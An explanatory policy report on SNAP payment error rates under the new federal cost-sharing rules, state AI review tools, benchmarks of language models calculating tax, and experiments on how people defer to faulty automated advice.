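| 6% to 7.99% | 5% of benefits | 6 |
| 8% to 9.99% | 10% of benefits | 16 |
| 10% to 13.32% | 15% of benefits | 13 |
| 13.33% or more | 15% of benefits, after a delay | 6 and Washington, D.C. |

A small change in a state's error rate near a limit can greatly change how much it owes. Missouri distributes about $1.5 billion in benefits a year and had an error rate of 8.7% in 2025. At that rate it would owe $150 million, compared with $75 million at 7.99% and nothing at 5.99%. The Department of Agriculture had not issued rules on how cost-sharing would work by October 2026, so it was unclear whether it would allow for chance variation in the sample.

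For the first year of cost-sharing, a state can use its 2025 or 2026 payment error rate, whichever is lower. After that, its share of the cost depends on its error rate from three years earlier. When the 2025 rates were published, APHSA (2026), which represents state agencies, pointed out that they mostly reflect how states worked before the law.

The law also makes checking more expensive for states. Since October 2026 they have had to pay 75% of the programme's administrative costs, up from about half, and those costs include the wages of staff hired to find errors.

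### How a worse rate can save money

For states with an error rate of at least 13.33% in 2025, cost-sharing is postponed by a year, to October 2028. For states with that rate in 2026, it is postponed to October 2029.

Florida's 2025 payment error rate of 12.97% was too low to qualify for the delay, so the state may have to pay $1 billion a year from October 2027. But its unofficial rate for 2026 is above 14%. If the final figure is at least 13.33%, the state will owe nothing until fiscal year 2030, according to state economists cited in WLRN's *Increasing SNAP error rates could be good news for Florida (really)*. The higher error rate could therefore save Florida up to $2 billion over two years.

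Opponents and supporters of cost-sharing both object to the special delay for states with high error rates. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance* argues that the delay penalises states with better accuracy, and calls for postponing the whole scheme. The Cato Institute's *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors* argues for keeping the October 2027 deadline and abolishing the delay. It cites news reports from New Mexico and a whistleblower's allegation in Maryland as signs that officials might keep error rates high to qualify. An allegation is weak evidence that anyone has done so, but the schedule clearly creates an incentive to do it.

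A bill that the Senate Agriculture Committee has approved would weaken but not remove the incentive. Cost-sharing would start a year later for all states, and a state could delay payment until fiscal year 2030 only if its payment error rate was at least 13.33% in both 2025 and 2026. Florida would not qualify because its 2025 rate was below that threshold. The House version would not change current law.

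### Fewer errors or fewer recipients

A state can also lower its error rate by removing households whose benefits are hard to calculate. Suppose a state pays out $1 million, of which $80,000 is wrong, for an error rate of 8%. It then ends the benefits of people with irregular earnings, who had been receiving $100,000, including $30,000 in errors. The state now pays $900,000, of which $50,000 is wrong, and its rate is 5.6%. Its share of the cost would drop from 10% to nothing, even if every household it removed had been entitled to help.

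Arizona has removed hundreds of thousands of people from SNAP in a year and a half, a larger proportion than any other state, and named a lower error rate as one of its goals, according to KJZZ's *DES projects Arizona won’t avoid federal penalties caused by SNAP changes* (2026). Some of them may have become ineligible under the stricter work requirements in the 2025 law. The payment error rate does not measure how many should have stayed on, because it covers only people who are still being paid.

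Arizona's official payment error rate rose from 8.8% to 10.8% in 2025. The Cato Institute reports a preliminary 6.48% for 2026, based on data to June, whereas the state's budget request projects 8%. At 8%, Arizona would owe nearly $150 million, about twice what it would owe at 6.48%.

States also check refusals. The Michigan Department of Health and Human Services, for example, explains that its quality reviewers examine decisions to deny, suspend or end benefits. Nationally, 44.5% of such cases had a fault in 2023, according to an unofficial dashboard that leppekja describes in *Visualizing SNAP Performance Indicators*. That figure includes procedural faults, so the share of people who wrongly lost or were denied benefits must be lower. But even a large rise in wrongful refusals would not increase what a state owes under the new law.

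### What Michigan's AI does with a case

Michigan uses AI to review SNAP cases before payment. Software reads documents such as payslips and enters the details, which staff can verify. Before a worker approves the case, the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant checks it for inconsistencies. This tool runs on Google's Vertex AI platform and combines AI with fixed rules, according to States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns about past* (2026) and Blake, in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*.

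Suppose Luis's payslip shows $1,200 but the case record has $1,020. A tool of this kind could flag the mismatch, and an eligibility specialist would compare the two figures and correct the record or dismiss the flag. This is easier than approving a total because the specialist knows where to look. The tool could do little about a second job that Luis had never mentioned. It might also miss a payslip that the scanning software had misread, if it relied on the same scan.

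The state says that specialists remain responsible for every decision. How much they contribute depends partly on what the tool shows them. A worker who sees both wage figures can quickly resolve the discrepancy, while one who sees only a warning has to search the file or trust the software.

David Knezek, the health department's chief operating officer, told state senators in March 2026 that the tool had reviewed 17,500 cases in three months and found more than $150,000 in potential errors. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments across* attributes those potential errors to about 1,500 of the reviews, whereas Blake attributes them to all 17,500.

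The tool found about $100 per case in the first version and less than $9 in the second. If the average household received $350 a month and 10% of the money was wrong, the average case would contain $35 of error. The $100 figure could mean that the tool targeted cases with errors well, raised many false alarms or counted errors over several months. The $9 figure would mean that it missed about three-quarters of the error, even if every flag was right.

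Neither version measures accuracy, because these were potential errors. Michigan has not disclosed how often the tool flags a correct case, how many of its flags staff confirmed, or how many errors it missed. A second review of a random sample of cases, including those with no flags, would provide all three figures.

### The civil liberties objections

The ACLU of Michigan asked the department for records about the tool in a letter of 30 July 2026 (*Michigan's Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications*, 2026). It recalled MiDAS, the state's earlier fraud software, and objected to introducing another system with so little public discussion. Its main concern is that the cost-sharing rules penalise overpayments but not wrongful refusals, which gives the state a reason to prefer a tool that leans towards refusal.

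The group also worries about applicants with complicated circumstances or limited English. A language model could misread their documents more often, and they may find it harder to answer questions about a false flag. The group's letter does not identify anyone who lost benefits because of the tool, and the group asks for the test results that could show whether this is happening.

Another objection concerns federal approval. Under guidance from February 2025, states must get approval from the Food and Nutrition Service, the part of the Department of Agriculture that ran SNAP, before using machine-learning tools to assess benefits. A state has to explain how the tool will affect access and staff duties, how it will monitor accuracy, and how someone could audit an individual result for an appeal. The ACLU asked for Michigan's application, or any documents explaining why the state had not applied.

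Knezek told senators that the tool could target cases "most likely for fraud", which gave critics another reason for concern. Most payment errors are honest mistakes, and software that treats an inconsistency as a sign of fraud could lead staff to suspect people who had only misunderstood a form. Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, told States Newsroom that reviewers need to understand the limits of AI so they do not defer to it too much.

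### Other states' checks

Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that more states are using AI in benefit programmes, and that advocates see little evidence of safeguards. Nevada spent about $1 million on software from SAS that gives possible errors a risk score so that staff can check the most likely ones first. SAS says the system helped staff identify $130,000 a month in overpayments during its first two months. Nevada says it has not caused wrongful refusals or delays, but the published figures do not cover underpayments or false alarms. West Virginia has bought the same software for nearly $900,000 and expects it to be fully working by early 2027.

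Indiana put more of its effort into staff, funding 65 positions for a central team that reviews extra cases before payment. It also added alerts for common errors to its computer system. Its preliminary payment error rate for 2026 is 6.06%, down from 9.77% in 2025. The team may explain much of the drop, but 38 states and Washington, D.C., report lower preliminary rates, so some of it may have other causes. Indiana's rate is still just above the limit, and federal staff may find more errors when they check its sample.

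### Did AI fail in Florida?

Florida's legislature set aside $4 million in 2026 for a contractor to find SNAP errors with machine learning. Democratic lawmakers questioned the plan in August, according to WLRN's *Democratic lawmakers raise questions over state plans to use AI to review* (2026). Seven members of Congress called the technology "relatively unproven" in a letter quoted in the article.

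In November, WLRN's *Florida SNAP error rates are on the rise* said the legislature's effort "appears to have had the opposite effect". The average error rate for the fiscal year had risen from 14.49% through March to 14.52% through April and 14.61% through May.

But Florida did not sign the contract until 11 September, more than three months after the last payments covered by those figures. The contractor could not have affected the rates, so they are not evidence of whether its AI works.

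Even the final 2026 rate, due in June 2027, will be little use as a test. The contract covered less than three weeks of the fiscal year, which ended on 30 September, and the contractor presumably needed some of that time to set up. Fiscal year 2027 will be the first full year with the contractor, and on the usual timetable its official rate will not appear until June 2028.

A more plausible explanation for part of the increase is that states had to apply new eligibility rules at short notice. For a 120-day grace period, mistakes with the new rules would not count towards their error rates. The Department of Agriculture counted this period from the day the law took effect, but took almost four months to explain the changes for noncitizens, which left states one day of it to apply them. In September 2026 a federal judge ruled that this was not enough time, and in November the department allowed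 states to recalculate their rates.

Recalculation could leave Florida worse off if it brought the state's 2026 payment error rate below 13.33% but not below 10%. Florida would then lose its delay in sharing benefit costs and owe 15% of them from October 2027.

### A simulation of three ways to choose cases

Chohlas-Wood, a researcher at New York University, used federal quality control records to compare three ways of directing reviews before payment. The study took errors that reviewers had already found and simulated which ones an AI tool might flag and which of those staff might then correct, but it did not test a real AI system.

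The first method uses a risk score. A statistical model trained on cases from fiscal years 2022 and 2023 predicts which households are more likely to have payment errors, using facts such as household size, income and rent. It ranks the 2024 cases by risk, and reviewers start with the highest. The score does not identify the error, so reviewers have to search the same parts of every file, such as earnings or housing costs.

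Under the AI-flag method, a language model would instead compare the documents in every file with the caseworker's entries, the calculations and the state's written policy. Reviewers would check only the discrepancies it flagged. Under the combined method, reviewers would check all the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, then search the unflagged cases in order of risk.

| Assumption | Search of one part of a file | Check of one AI flag |
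|---|---|---|
| Staff time | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Chance of correcting a real error | 50% | 80% |

Chohlas-Wood also assumed that the AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in a file, and that 80% of its flags would be real errors. Out of 100 visible errors, the AI would flag 80 and staff would correct 64. Staff would also have to review 20 false flags. The share of flagged errors that staff would correct was also assumed, not measured in experiments with human checkers.

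The simulation covered the 48 contiguous states and Washington, D.C., of which 27 started with error rates of at least 6%. Risk scores alone brought 25 of them below 6%, AI flags alone brought 19, and the combined method brought 26. In the 25 places where both risk scores and the combined method succeeded, risk scores typically took about seven times as much staff time as the combined method. The combined method took less staff time in 22 of them.

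AI flags worked much better in some states than in others because the AI could detect only some kinds of error. In California, the flags quickly brought the payment error rate below 6%, while risk scores needed about ten times as much staff time. In Massachusetts, too many errors were of kinds the AI could not detect, so reviewers ran out of flags before the rate fell far enough and had to search unflagged files.

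The combined method failed only in Washington, D.C., where it eliminated 55% of error dollars instead of the roughly 57% needed, partly because reviewers did not search flagged cases for other errors. A version that let them do so brought the payment error rate below 6% in all 27 places, but usually at a higher cost.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The number of successes depends most on which errors the AI can detect. Risk scores alone bring 25 places below 6% in every row of this table, because the changes between rows affect only the flags.

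| Changed assumption | AI flags alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 26 |
| AI flags 60% of visible errors | 17 | 25 |
| AI flags all visible errors | 21 | 27 |
| Staff correct 60% of real flagged errors | 17 | 24 |
| Staff correct all real flagged errors | 21 | 27 |
| AI sees fewer kinds of error | 14 | 25 |
| AI also sees unreported information | 27 | 27 |

To find Luis's undisclosed job (the last row), the tool would need wage records from employers or another source outside the file, not just a better language model.

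The sevenfold saving follows largely from the assumed working times and success rates. In an hour, a reviewer can check 12 flags and correct between seven and eight errors, or search six parts of unflagged files. If three in ten of those parts contained an error and the reviewer corrected half of the errors, they would correct about one in the hour.

Those search times may be too long. Chohlas-Wood cites a state where experienced caseworkers checked earned and unearned income in under five minutes per case. The simulation allows 20 minutes for the same two searches. When Chohlas-Wood halved the search time, the cost ratio fell from about 7 to 3.5. Halving it again, to roughly that state's time, would put the ratio between 1.8 and 3.5 if the faster searches found as many errors.

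The gap would also narrow if reviewers corrected 80% of the errors in the parts of a file they searched, instead of 50%. Risk scores would then cost 2.8 times as much as the combined method. Even a score that perfectly identified the cases with errors would cost three times as much, because reviewers would still have to find the error in each case. The combined method stayed cheaper in most places under every assumption tested, so that result is more certain than the exact ratio.

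Other simplifications make the targets look easier to reach. The public records leave out households that reviewers found ineligible, so the starting error rates are generally a few percentage points lower than the official ones. For each budget, the study chose the most successful set of parts to search after seeing the results, which a real agency could not do. The costs include staff time for reviews but not the software.

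The simulation also assumes that the AI misses each error independently and with the same probability, but real AI errors may cluster. A model might miss most of the errors in handwritten payslips or in the accounts of self-employed people, and its mistakes would then repeatedly affect the same kinds of household. Chohlas-Wood recommends first comparing AI flags with independent human assessments, then running pilots to measure how accurately and quickly staff handle the flags.

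In the simulation, a false flag takes five minutes of staff time and does no other harm. In practice, a caseworker who trusted a false flag might reduce Luis's benefit or ask for a document Luis could not get. If Luis then lost the benefit altogether, the payment error rate would no longer include his case.

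## Language models that calculate tax, and when they should refer a case to a person

Michigan's AI only checks food assistance cases before a worker approves them. A language model could also calculate the amount itself, and researchers have tested this mostly on US income tax. In one design, the model reads the law and the facts and works out the tax. In another, it translates the law and the facts into a program, which separate software runs to calculate the tax.

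### One tax rule, two designs

Under an invented tax, people deduct $2,000 from their income for themselves and $2,000 for each dependent. They pay 10% on the first $20,000 of what remains and 20% on the rest. Omar earns $34,000 and supports his father, so his taxable income is $30,000 and he owes $4,000.

A model that calculates the tax directly might leave out the deduction for Omar himself and get $4,400, or apply the 20% rate to the whole $30,000 and get $6,000. It could also make an arithmetic error, and a second run might give a different answer.

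A language model can translate the tax rule and the facts of a case into a programming language such as Prolog, which suits logical rules. One line might be `income(omar, 34000)` and another `dependent(omar, father)`. Software called a solver then calculates the tax, so the arithmetic is reliable. But the solver cannot check whether the translation is right. If Omar's father has a $9,000 pension and the model records it as Omar's income, the solver will return the same wrong amount, $5,800, every time it runs that program.

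An auditor could find that mistake by reading the program, but might miss it if they checked only the total. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) found that one of the published reference solutions to a legal test was a program that counted a dependent twice and left out the taxpayer. For Omar, the two mistakes would cancel out. If he also supported his daughter and the program counted both dependents twice, it would deduct $8,000 instead of $6,000, and his tax would be $400 too low.

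### One hundred tax cases

In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026) compared the designs on 100 invented cases from the SARA dataset, which two of them had helped create. SARA includes nine edited sections of US federal tax law, with hand-written Prolog versions of the law and of every case. An answer counted as right only if it matched the correct tax to the nearest dollar.

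The study, which first appeared in August 2025, covered nine models. It also tested a third method, in which the model translated only the facts and the solver used the hand-written law. The model received five similar cases that people had already translated. If a program produced no answer within ten seconds, the study counted the case as one to refer to a tax professional. The table shows the results for three OpenAI models.

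| Model | Method | Right | Wrong | Referred | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Calculates directly | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 |
| GPT-5 | Translates law and facts | 53 | 13 | 34 | $122.72 |
| GPT-5 | Translates facts only | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |
| o3 | Calculates directly | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,431.84 |
| o3 | Translates law and facts | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47.43 |
| o3 | Translates facts only | 81 | 13 | 6 | $60.26 |
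| GPT-4.1 | Calculates directly | 48 | 52 | 0 | $532.84 |
| GPT-4.1 | Translates law and facts | 39 | 31 | 30 | $228.89 |
| GPT-4.1 | Translates facts only | 87 | 8 | 5 | $247.99 |

GPT-5 gave fewer wrong answers when it translated both the law and the facts into a program than when it calculated the tax directly, but it also gave fewer right ones, because a third of its programs did not work. Smaller models could hardly do this translation, and one based on Llama 3.3 gave no answer in 97 of the 100 cases. All three OpenAI models got the most cases right when people had already translated the law, but translating it takes a lot of skilled work before the first case can be calculated.

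### The break-even price

The last column of the table puts a price on errors and referrals, based on US tax penalties.

| Result | Cost |
|---|---|
| Tax too high | The whole excess |
| Tax too low by more than $5,000 and more than 10% of the tax due | 20% of the shortfall |
| Tax too low by a smaller amount | Nothing |
| No answer | $270 |

The tax agency estimates that an average American spends $270 on filing a return. The break-even price is the average cost over the 100 cases. A company that promised to cover its customers' losses would have to charge at least that much, plus the cost of running the model, which is less than $1.

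Charging Omar $4,400 would cost $400, while charging him $3,600 would cost nothing, although both answers are equally wrong. Referring every case would cost $270. Having GPT-5 calculate the tax directly cost slightly more, though the margin of error was nearly as large as the cost.

The $15.78 is low even though GPT-5 got almost one in ten of its answers wrong. The five referrals account for $13.50 of it. The nine wrong answers add only $2.28, because most of the errors must have been small or in the taxpayer's favour. A tax office would also count the missing revenue, and a benefits agency would have to put a different cost on underpayments, since a family that is a few hundred dollars short may miss the rent.

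A few cases can also account for most of the price. A system that always answered $0 would cost $16,227 per case. At a 20% penalty, that means the average tax due in the test was at least $81,000, an amount few households owe.

### When two answers disagree

The researchers also ran each system twice and accepted an answer only if both runs agreed. Otherwise they counted the case as a referral. They also tried pairing different methods, such as a direct calculation with a translation.

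| Model and check | Right | Wrong | Referred | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, translates facts twice | 81 | 5 | 14 | $40.08 |
| GPT-4.1, translates facts and calculates directly | 47 | 0 | 53 | $143.10 |
| GPT-5, translates facts twice | 84 | 6 | 10 | $29.28 |

Running the translation twice with GPT-4.1 cut the price from $247.99 to $40.08. It removed three wrong answers, at least one of them very expensive, and added nine referrals. The referrals would have been worth making even if each had cost about $2,500, but that figure depends heavily on one or a few large errors.

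For GPT-5, the second run raised the price from $15.78 to $29.28. (The article's discussion gives $15.78 as the price of the double-checked version, but its results table lists it for a single run.) The second run removed three wrong answers here too, but the total cost of the errors stayed at $228, so those three had probably added nothing under the formula. An agency with a duty to charge the correct tax would still want to catch them.

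When two methods were paired, GPT-4.1 gave no wrong answers, but more than half the cases went to a person. The 47 correct answers in a row are still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%. The formula also treats the person as always right, but staff decisions in Michigan and at the US veterans' department give little reason to expect that.

Agreement between two runs is weak evidence that an answer is correct when both runs can produce the same error. When GPT-5 calculated the tax directly in two runs, it gave the same wrong answer both times in nine cases.

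### Facts that contradict each other

A case with faulty facts may need a person, however well the model calculates. In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) inserted contradictions into SARA cases, such as a statement that a couple filed both jointly and separately. They told six models to return either an amount or no answer.

The four most accurate models had solved 89% to 97% of the original cases to within 10%. On the contradictory versions, they returned the original answer 63% to 76% of the time, with no warning. Running the same model three times helped little, since the answers disagreed in only 11% to 35% of these cases. (Some models ran at a setting that reduces random variation, so disagreement might catch more at other settings.)

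The same four models did much better when asked, in a separate request, to check the facts without calculating anything. They caught 75% to 83% of the contradictions and wrongly reported a contradiction in at most 5.5% of the sound cases. They caught only 30% to 59% of the contradictions about dependents, partly because a child in the household is not always legally a dependent.

The check was of little use for finding missing facts. Across all six models, it reported something missing in 80% of the original cases, so an agency that acted on those warnings would refer most of its work to staff. When the researchers did remove a figure such as income, the models usually declined to answer or gave an unsupported number. Qwen3.7-Plus returned $0 in up to 47% of these cases, which a tax office could mistake for a finding that the person owes nothing.

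### Whole tax returns

SARA tests the calculation of a single amount under a small part of the law. Column Tax, an American tax software company, built a test of whole federal returns from the cases it uses to check its own product. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) reported in July 2025 that the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 32.35% of 51 fairly simple returns completely right. If each line could be off by up to $5, it got 51.96% of the returns right.

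One common mistake was to calculate tax from the rates when the official instructions require people with incomes below $100,000 to look it up in a table. For a single parent with $26,000 of taxable income, Claude Opus 4 applied the rates and got $2,789, but the table gives $2,792.

Newer models have done better, especially when they write a program. In *Law and Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models turn the official forms and instructions into code that could calculate any return. In the best version, they ran the code on trial returns from a free tax program and had the model rewrite whatever gave a wrong result. They then tested the code on TaxCalcBench returns for 2025 that they had kept out of this process.

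| Method with GPT-6 | Returns completely right |
|---|---|
| Calculates directly | 38% |
| Calculates directly, with web search | 66% |
| Writes a program in one attempt | 95% |
| Writes a program and repairs it | 100% |

The percentages suggest that the direct calculations covered 50 returns and the programs only 40, so the comparison is not exact. The gap is still too large to be explained by the different number of returns.

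The finished program is a rules-based system, so any fault in it repeats on every return it affects. GPT-5.5's program for 2024 got the refund line wrong, so every return with a refund was wrong and only 35% of returns were correct. The test returns also ran only about 73% of the branches in the 2025 code, so even a perfect score would leave the rest untested. Human-written code has faults too. When the researchers compared 50 pieces of one model's program with the reference version, seven differed. Six of the differences were the model's mistakes, but the seventh was an error in the reference code, which gave widowed taxpayers $400,000 where the instructions specify $200,000.

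### Tests where the model must find the facts

TaxCalcBench assumes that somebody has collected every document and entered every figure correctly. Columbia DAPLab's *TaxLab* instead withholds some facts, which a simulated taxpayer supplies only if the model asks the right question. On 55 invented returns for 2025, Claude Fable 5.1 had the best result for the final outcome, at 81.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 did best on the stricter measure, getting every key field right in 64.0% of returns.

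Models also make errors when reading documents. In April 2026, *Realm*, from the AI company micro1, tested three models on preparing complete tax returns from realistic wage slips and investment statements. They passed about 50% of the checks on figures copied from the documents, 40% on intermediate sums and 23% on final amounts. Those models are now several versions old.

For benefits, the closest equivalent is *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), which the testing company Vals AI built with funding from the Center for Civic Futures. It uses 459 questions that people might ask about US food assistance, and policy experts validated the marking criteria. Claude Opus 5 had the best score in October 2026, at 76.93%. The score measures the quality of guidance, not the share of benefit awards that a model would get right.

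Its most useful result is that letting models ask the applicant follow-up questions raised the average score from 28.2% to 52.7% in the June version, while web search alone raised it only to 32.7%. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026), in which models answer research questions on corporate tax, reports a best score of 87.97% for calculations.

### Leaked cases and faulty marking

SARA has been public since 2020, so models may have seen its cases during training. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues tested this in *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) with a quiz in which models had to pick the original wording of a case among paraphrases. After a correction for guessing, Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90.5% and the older GPT-4o at least 24.5%. A model that recognises a case may not remember the answer, so the researchers also changed the figures in the cases and in the law.

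| Model and method | Original cases right | Right after both changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, calculates directly | 82% | 66% |
| GPT-5.1, translates facts | 83% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, calculates directly | 70% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, translates facts | 83% | 84% |

Performance generally declined less with translation, though o4-mini still fell from 85% to 70%. The translating models had an advantage because the solver already contained the amended law, so they only had to record the facts.

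Leaks are less of a worry for TaxLab because its cases had not yet been released. The 2024 returns in TaxCalcBench have been online since July 2025, but GPT-6 scored 38% on the 2025 returns, which suggests that it had not memorised their answers.

Mistakes in the marking can distort scores even more. Xiao and Cai found that the scoring program for one popular version of SARA deleted decimal points, so it read an answer of $259,487.13 as almost $26 million. The program also mishandled cases with no tax due. After they corrected it, the number of accepted answers for each of three models rose from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91. In another tax test, 27 of the 300 official answers were wrong because the code that produced them let a line go below zero when the form forbids it.

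### From a test score to a tax office

These scores don't measure error rates for real cases, because the test designers chose cases to cover many rules, whereas a quality control sample reflects how often each situation occurs. The tests are also small. Getting 40 out of 40 returns right is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%. Across the US tax system, even one wrong return in a thousand would mean more than 160,000 wrong returns a year.

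The tests do not include people who forget to report a second job, or clerks who mistype a wage or correct a strange result, so the error rate in real use could be higher or lower than in the tests. To measure it, an agency could run a model alongside its existing system without using the model's results to pay anyone, then have staff investigate a random sample of cases, including cases where the two systems agree.

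It is unclear whether any tax or benefits agency already lets a language model set amounts. Agencies may have more use for models that write the code for calculating them. The US tax agency's own filing system, Direct File, took more than two years and cost at least $16 million to build, according to Han and colleagues. Beeck Center's *The Digital Benefits Network and Massive Data Institute Experiment with AI* (2025) describes four experiments in using language models to turn benefit rules into software. Specialists could check such a program once, before it calculated anyone's benefit, while a model that calculated each award directly could make a new mistake in any of them.

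## Do people notice a wrong figure? Experiments, and the laws that rely on human checks

Jurayj and colleagues priced each referral as if the person who took over would always get the tax right. Experiments give some idea of how often people notice a wrong figure on a screen, even when they could check the sum in their heads.

### Calculators rigged to give wrong answers

In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) gave American university students six maths problems and an on-screen calculator. For half of the 240 students, the calculator added 15% to the answers to two problems. One asked how old a grandmother born in 1942 was in 1994, and the calculator showed 60 instead of 52. The other divided $6,766 of tuition by 12 credit hours, and the calculator showed $648 instead of $563.83. The students thought they were helping to test a tutoring program.

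The researchers counted students as suspicious if they entered the right answer despite the calculator's wrong one, or if they retyped the sum. Of those who used the calculator, 21% counted as suspicious about the age and 7% about the tuition. At the end, only four of the 120 students with a rigged calculator reported any suspicion of it.

A second study, with 120 students at another university, raised the error to 120%, which made the grandmother 114 years old. It also added two errors of a different kind, a wrong sign and an impossible product. A third study repeated the second with 122 students and offered the best performers a chance to win a $5 gift card.

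| Correct answer | Calculator showed | Suspicious, no prize | Suspicious, with prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 (age) | 60 | 21% | not tested |
| 563.83 (tuition) | 648 | 7% | not tested |
| 52 (age) | 114 | 61% | 55% |
| 563.83 (tuition) | about 1,240 | 15% | 30% |
| 63 (−9 × −7) | −63 | 58% | 39% |
| 0.45 (0.5 × 0.9) | 3.45 | 26% | 38% |

(The article prints 52% and 38% for the age and tuition problems with a prize, but its counts of 53 out of 96 and 28 out of 94 give the percentages in the table.)

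These rates probably overstate how many students avoided the wrong answer. The calculator repeated its error when a student retyped the sum, so some students who suspected an error may still have accepted the wrong answer. An official who reruns a faulty benefit calculation also gets the same wrong amount again.

Students with better number skills were more likely to be suspicious in all three studies. Putting the problem in everyday terms made students more suspicious when the error was large, because 114 is clearly wrong as the age of someone born in 1942 but could seem right as the answer to a subtraction. Students who saw only numbers were not significantly more suspicious when the error was 120% than when it was 15%. Making students wait four seconds for the answer did not help either. Students offered the prize scored higher on the other maths questions but were no more suspicious of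 the calculator.

A 15% error would turn Ana's $600 award into $690, which would not look absurd. Trained officials might notice wrong figures more often than students who had little at stake and no warning, but a benefit is harder to estimate than somebody's age.

People find more errors when their task is to look for them, but they still miss many. In an experiment that Raymond Panko published in 1999, 60 students inspected a spreadsheet with eight planted errors and could see its formulas. Working alone, they found 63% of the errors. Groups of three found 83%, but only by pooling what their members had already spotted.

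### Caseworkers given right and wrong advice

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to benefits work, reported in *LLMs in social services*. They recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles that help people with benefits. The caseworkers had four years' experience on average and do not decide claims themselves. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's food assistance rules, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment.

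A control group of 31 answered without advice. The other 94 saw, beside each question, a suggestion that appeared to come from a chatbot. The researchers had selected the suggestions in advance, and food assistance experts had checked them. The researchers also controlled how many suggestions were wrong, from none to 21 of the 45.

Without advice from a chatbot, caseworkers got 49% of the answers right. They got 57% right with the least accurate chatbots, which were right 53% to 73% of the time, and 76% with the most accurate, which were right at least 96% of the time. Even the least accurate chatbots helped on average, because the questions were hard and the caseworkers often did not know the answer.

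Wrong suggestions did the most damage on questions that caseworkers would have answered correctly without help. The next table covers the 35 questions for which at least some participants saw a wrong suggestion. Its last column, calculated from the other three, shows how often a chatbot must be right for its suggestions to do more good than harm.

| Questions | Right with no advice | Right with correct advice | Right with wrong advice | Break-even chatbot accuracy |
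|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

On easy questions, correct advice raised caseworkers' accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and wrong advice lowered it by about 45. A chatbot would therefore have to be right more than four times in five on these questions to avoid lowering accuracy on average. A real chatbot built for these caseworkers was right on 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions, and on 76% of a smaller set when it had to answer in its own words. It may do better on the easy questions.

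The 45-point drop is somewhat uncertain because only four of the questions were easy. The researchers also sorted questions by how well the control group answered them, so some probably counted as easy partly because that group had been lucky, which would exaggerate the drop.

Caseworkers could hardly tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one. The correlation between a chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Caseworkers reported following the chatbot's advice about 70% of the time, and this rate did not differ significantly with the quality of the advice. They also rejected good advice, and those whose chatbot was always right still answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly.

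Participants could not easily check the advice because the researchers had asked them not to look anything up. A caseworker in an office could open the policy manual, but might not. Participants spent about 37 seconds on a question with advice and 38 seconds on one without, even though the advice gave them more to read, so they do not seem to have taken extra time to examine it. These results suggest that the simulation of food assistance reviews was optimistic in assuming that false AI flags would only waste time.

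Trust had a similar effect in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on people who used a chatbot to search for information. Participants who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot's answer was right and worse when its first answer was wrong.

### Deference that depends on the advice

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the software raised no warning. For example, an official might approve Ana's award without noticing that it leaves out her child. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong result despite evidence against it. For example, the official might cut Ana's award because the software has attributed somebody else's wages to her.

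People do not always defer to computers more than to other people. In two experiments, participants had to weigh a prediction of a teacher's performance against evidence that contradicted it. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. But whatever the source, they were more likely to accept a low prediction if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The researchers did not find this pattern when they repeated the design with civil servants.

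*‘Just like I thought’* reports that Dutch police officers who tested a mock crime-prediction system followed its recommendations when these matched their own professional judgment. Explaining the recommendations did not change how much the officers trusted them. Such officers could correct a tool that contradicts what they know, but would miss any error that matches their own mistaken beliefs. Similarly, an official who believes that people with irregular earnings usually hide income may not question a false debt calculated for one of them.

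### Child-welfare screeners and a corrupted score

The best evidence that staff can resist a faulty tool comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide whether a report of neglect or abuse needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a statistical model that uses the family's records with public services to score each case from 1 to 20. The highest-risk cases are labeled "mandatory", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

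Some of the scores were wrong because faulty live database queries returned zeros for facts that were on file, such as past involvement with public services. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the launch, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate.

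Workers paid attention to the model. Before the launch, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71%. But they did not always follow it. They investigated 66% of all cases that carried the label and 57% of those that carried it by mistake.

Workers did better when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. These seem to have been good decisions, since more than half of the investigated families with understated scores went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others. In cases that should have carried the mandatory label, workers investigated at about the same rate regardless of the displayed score, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

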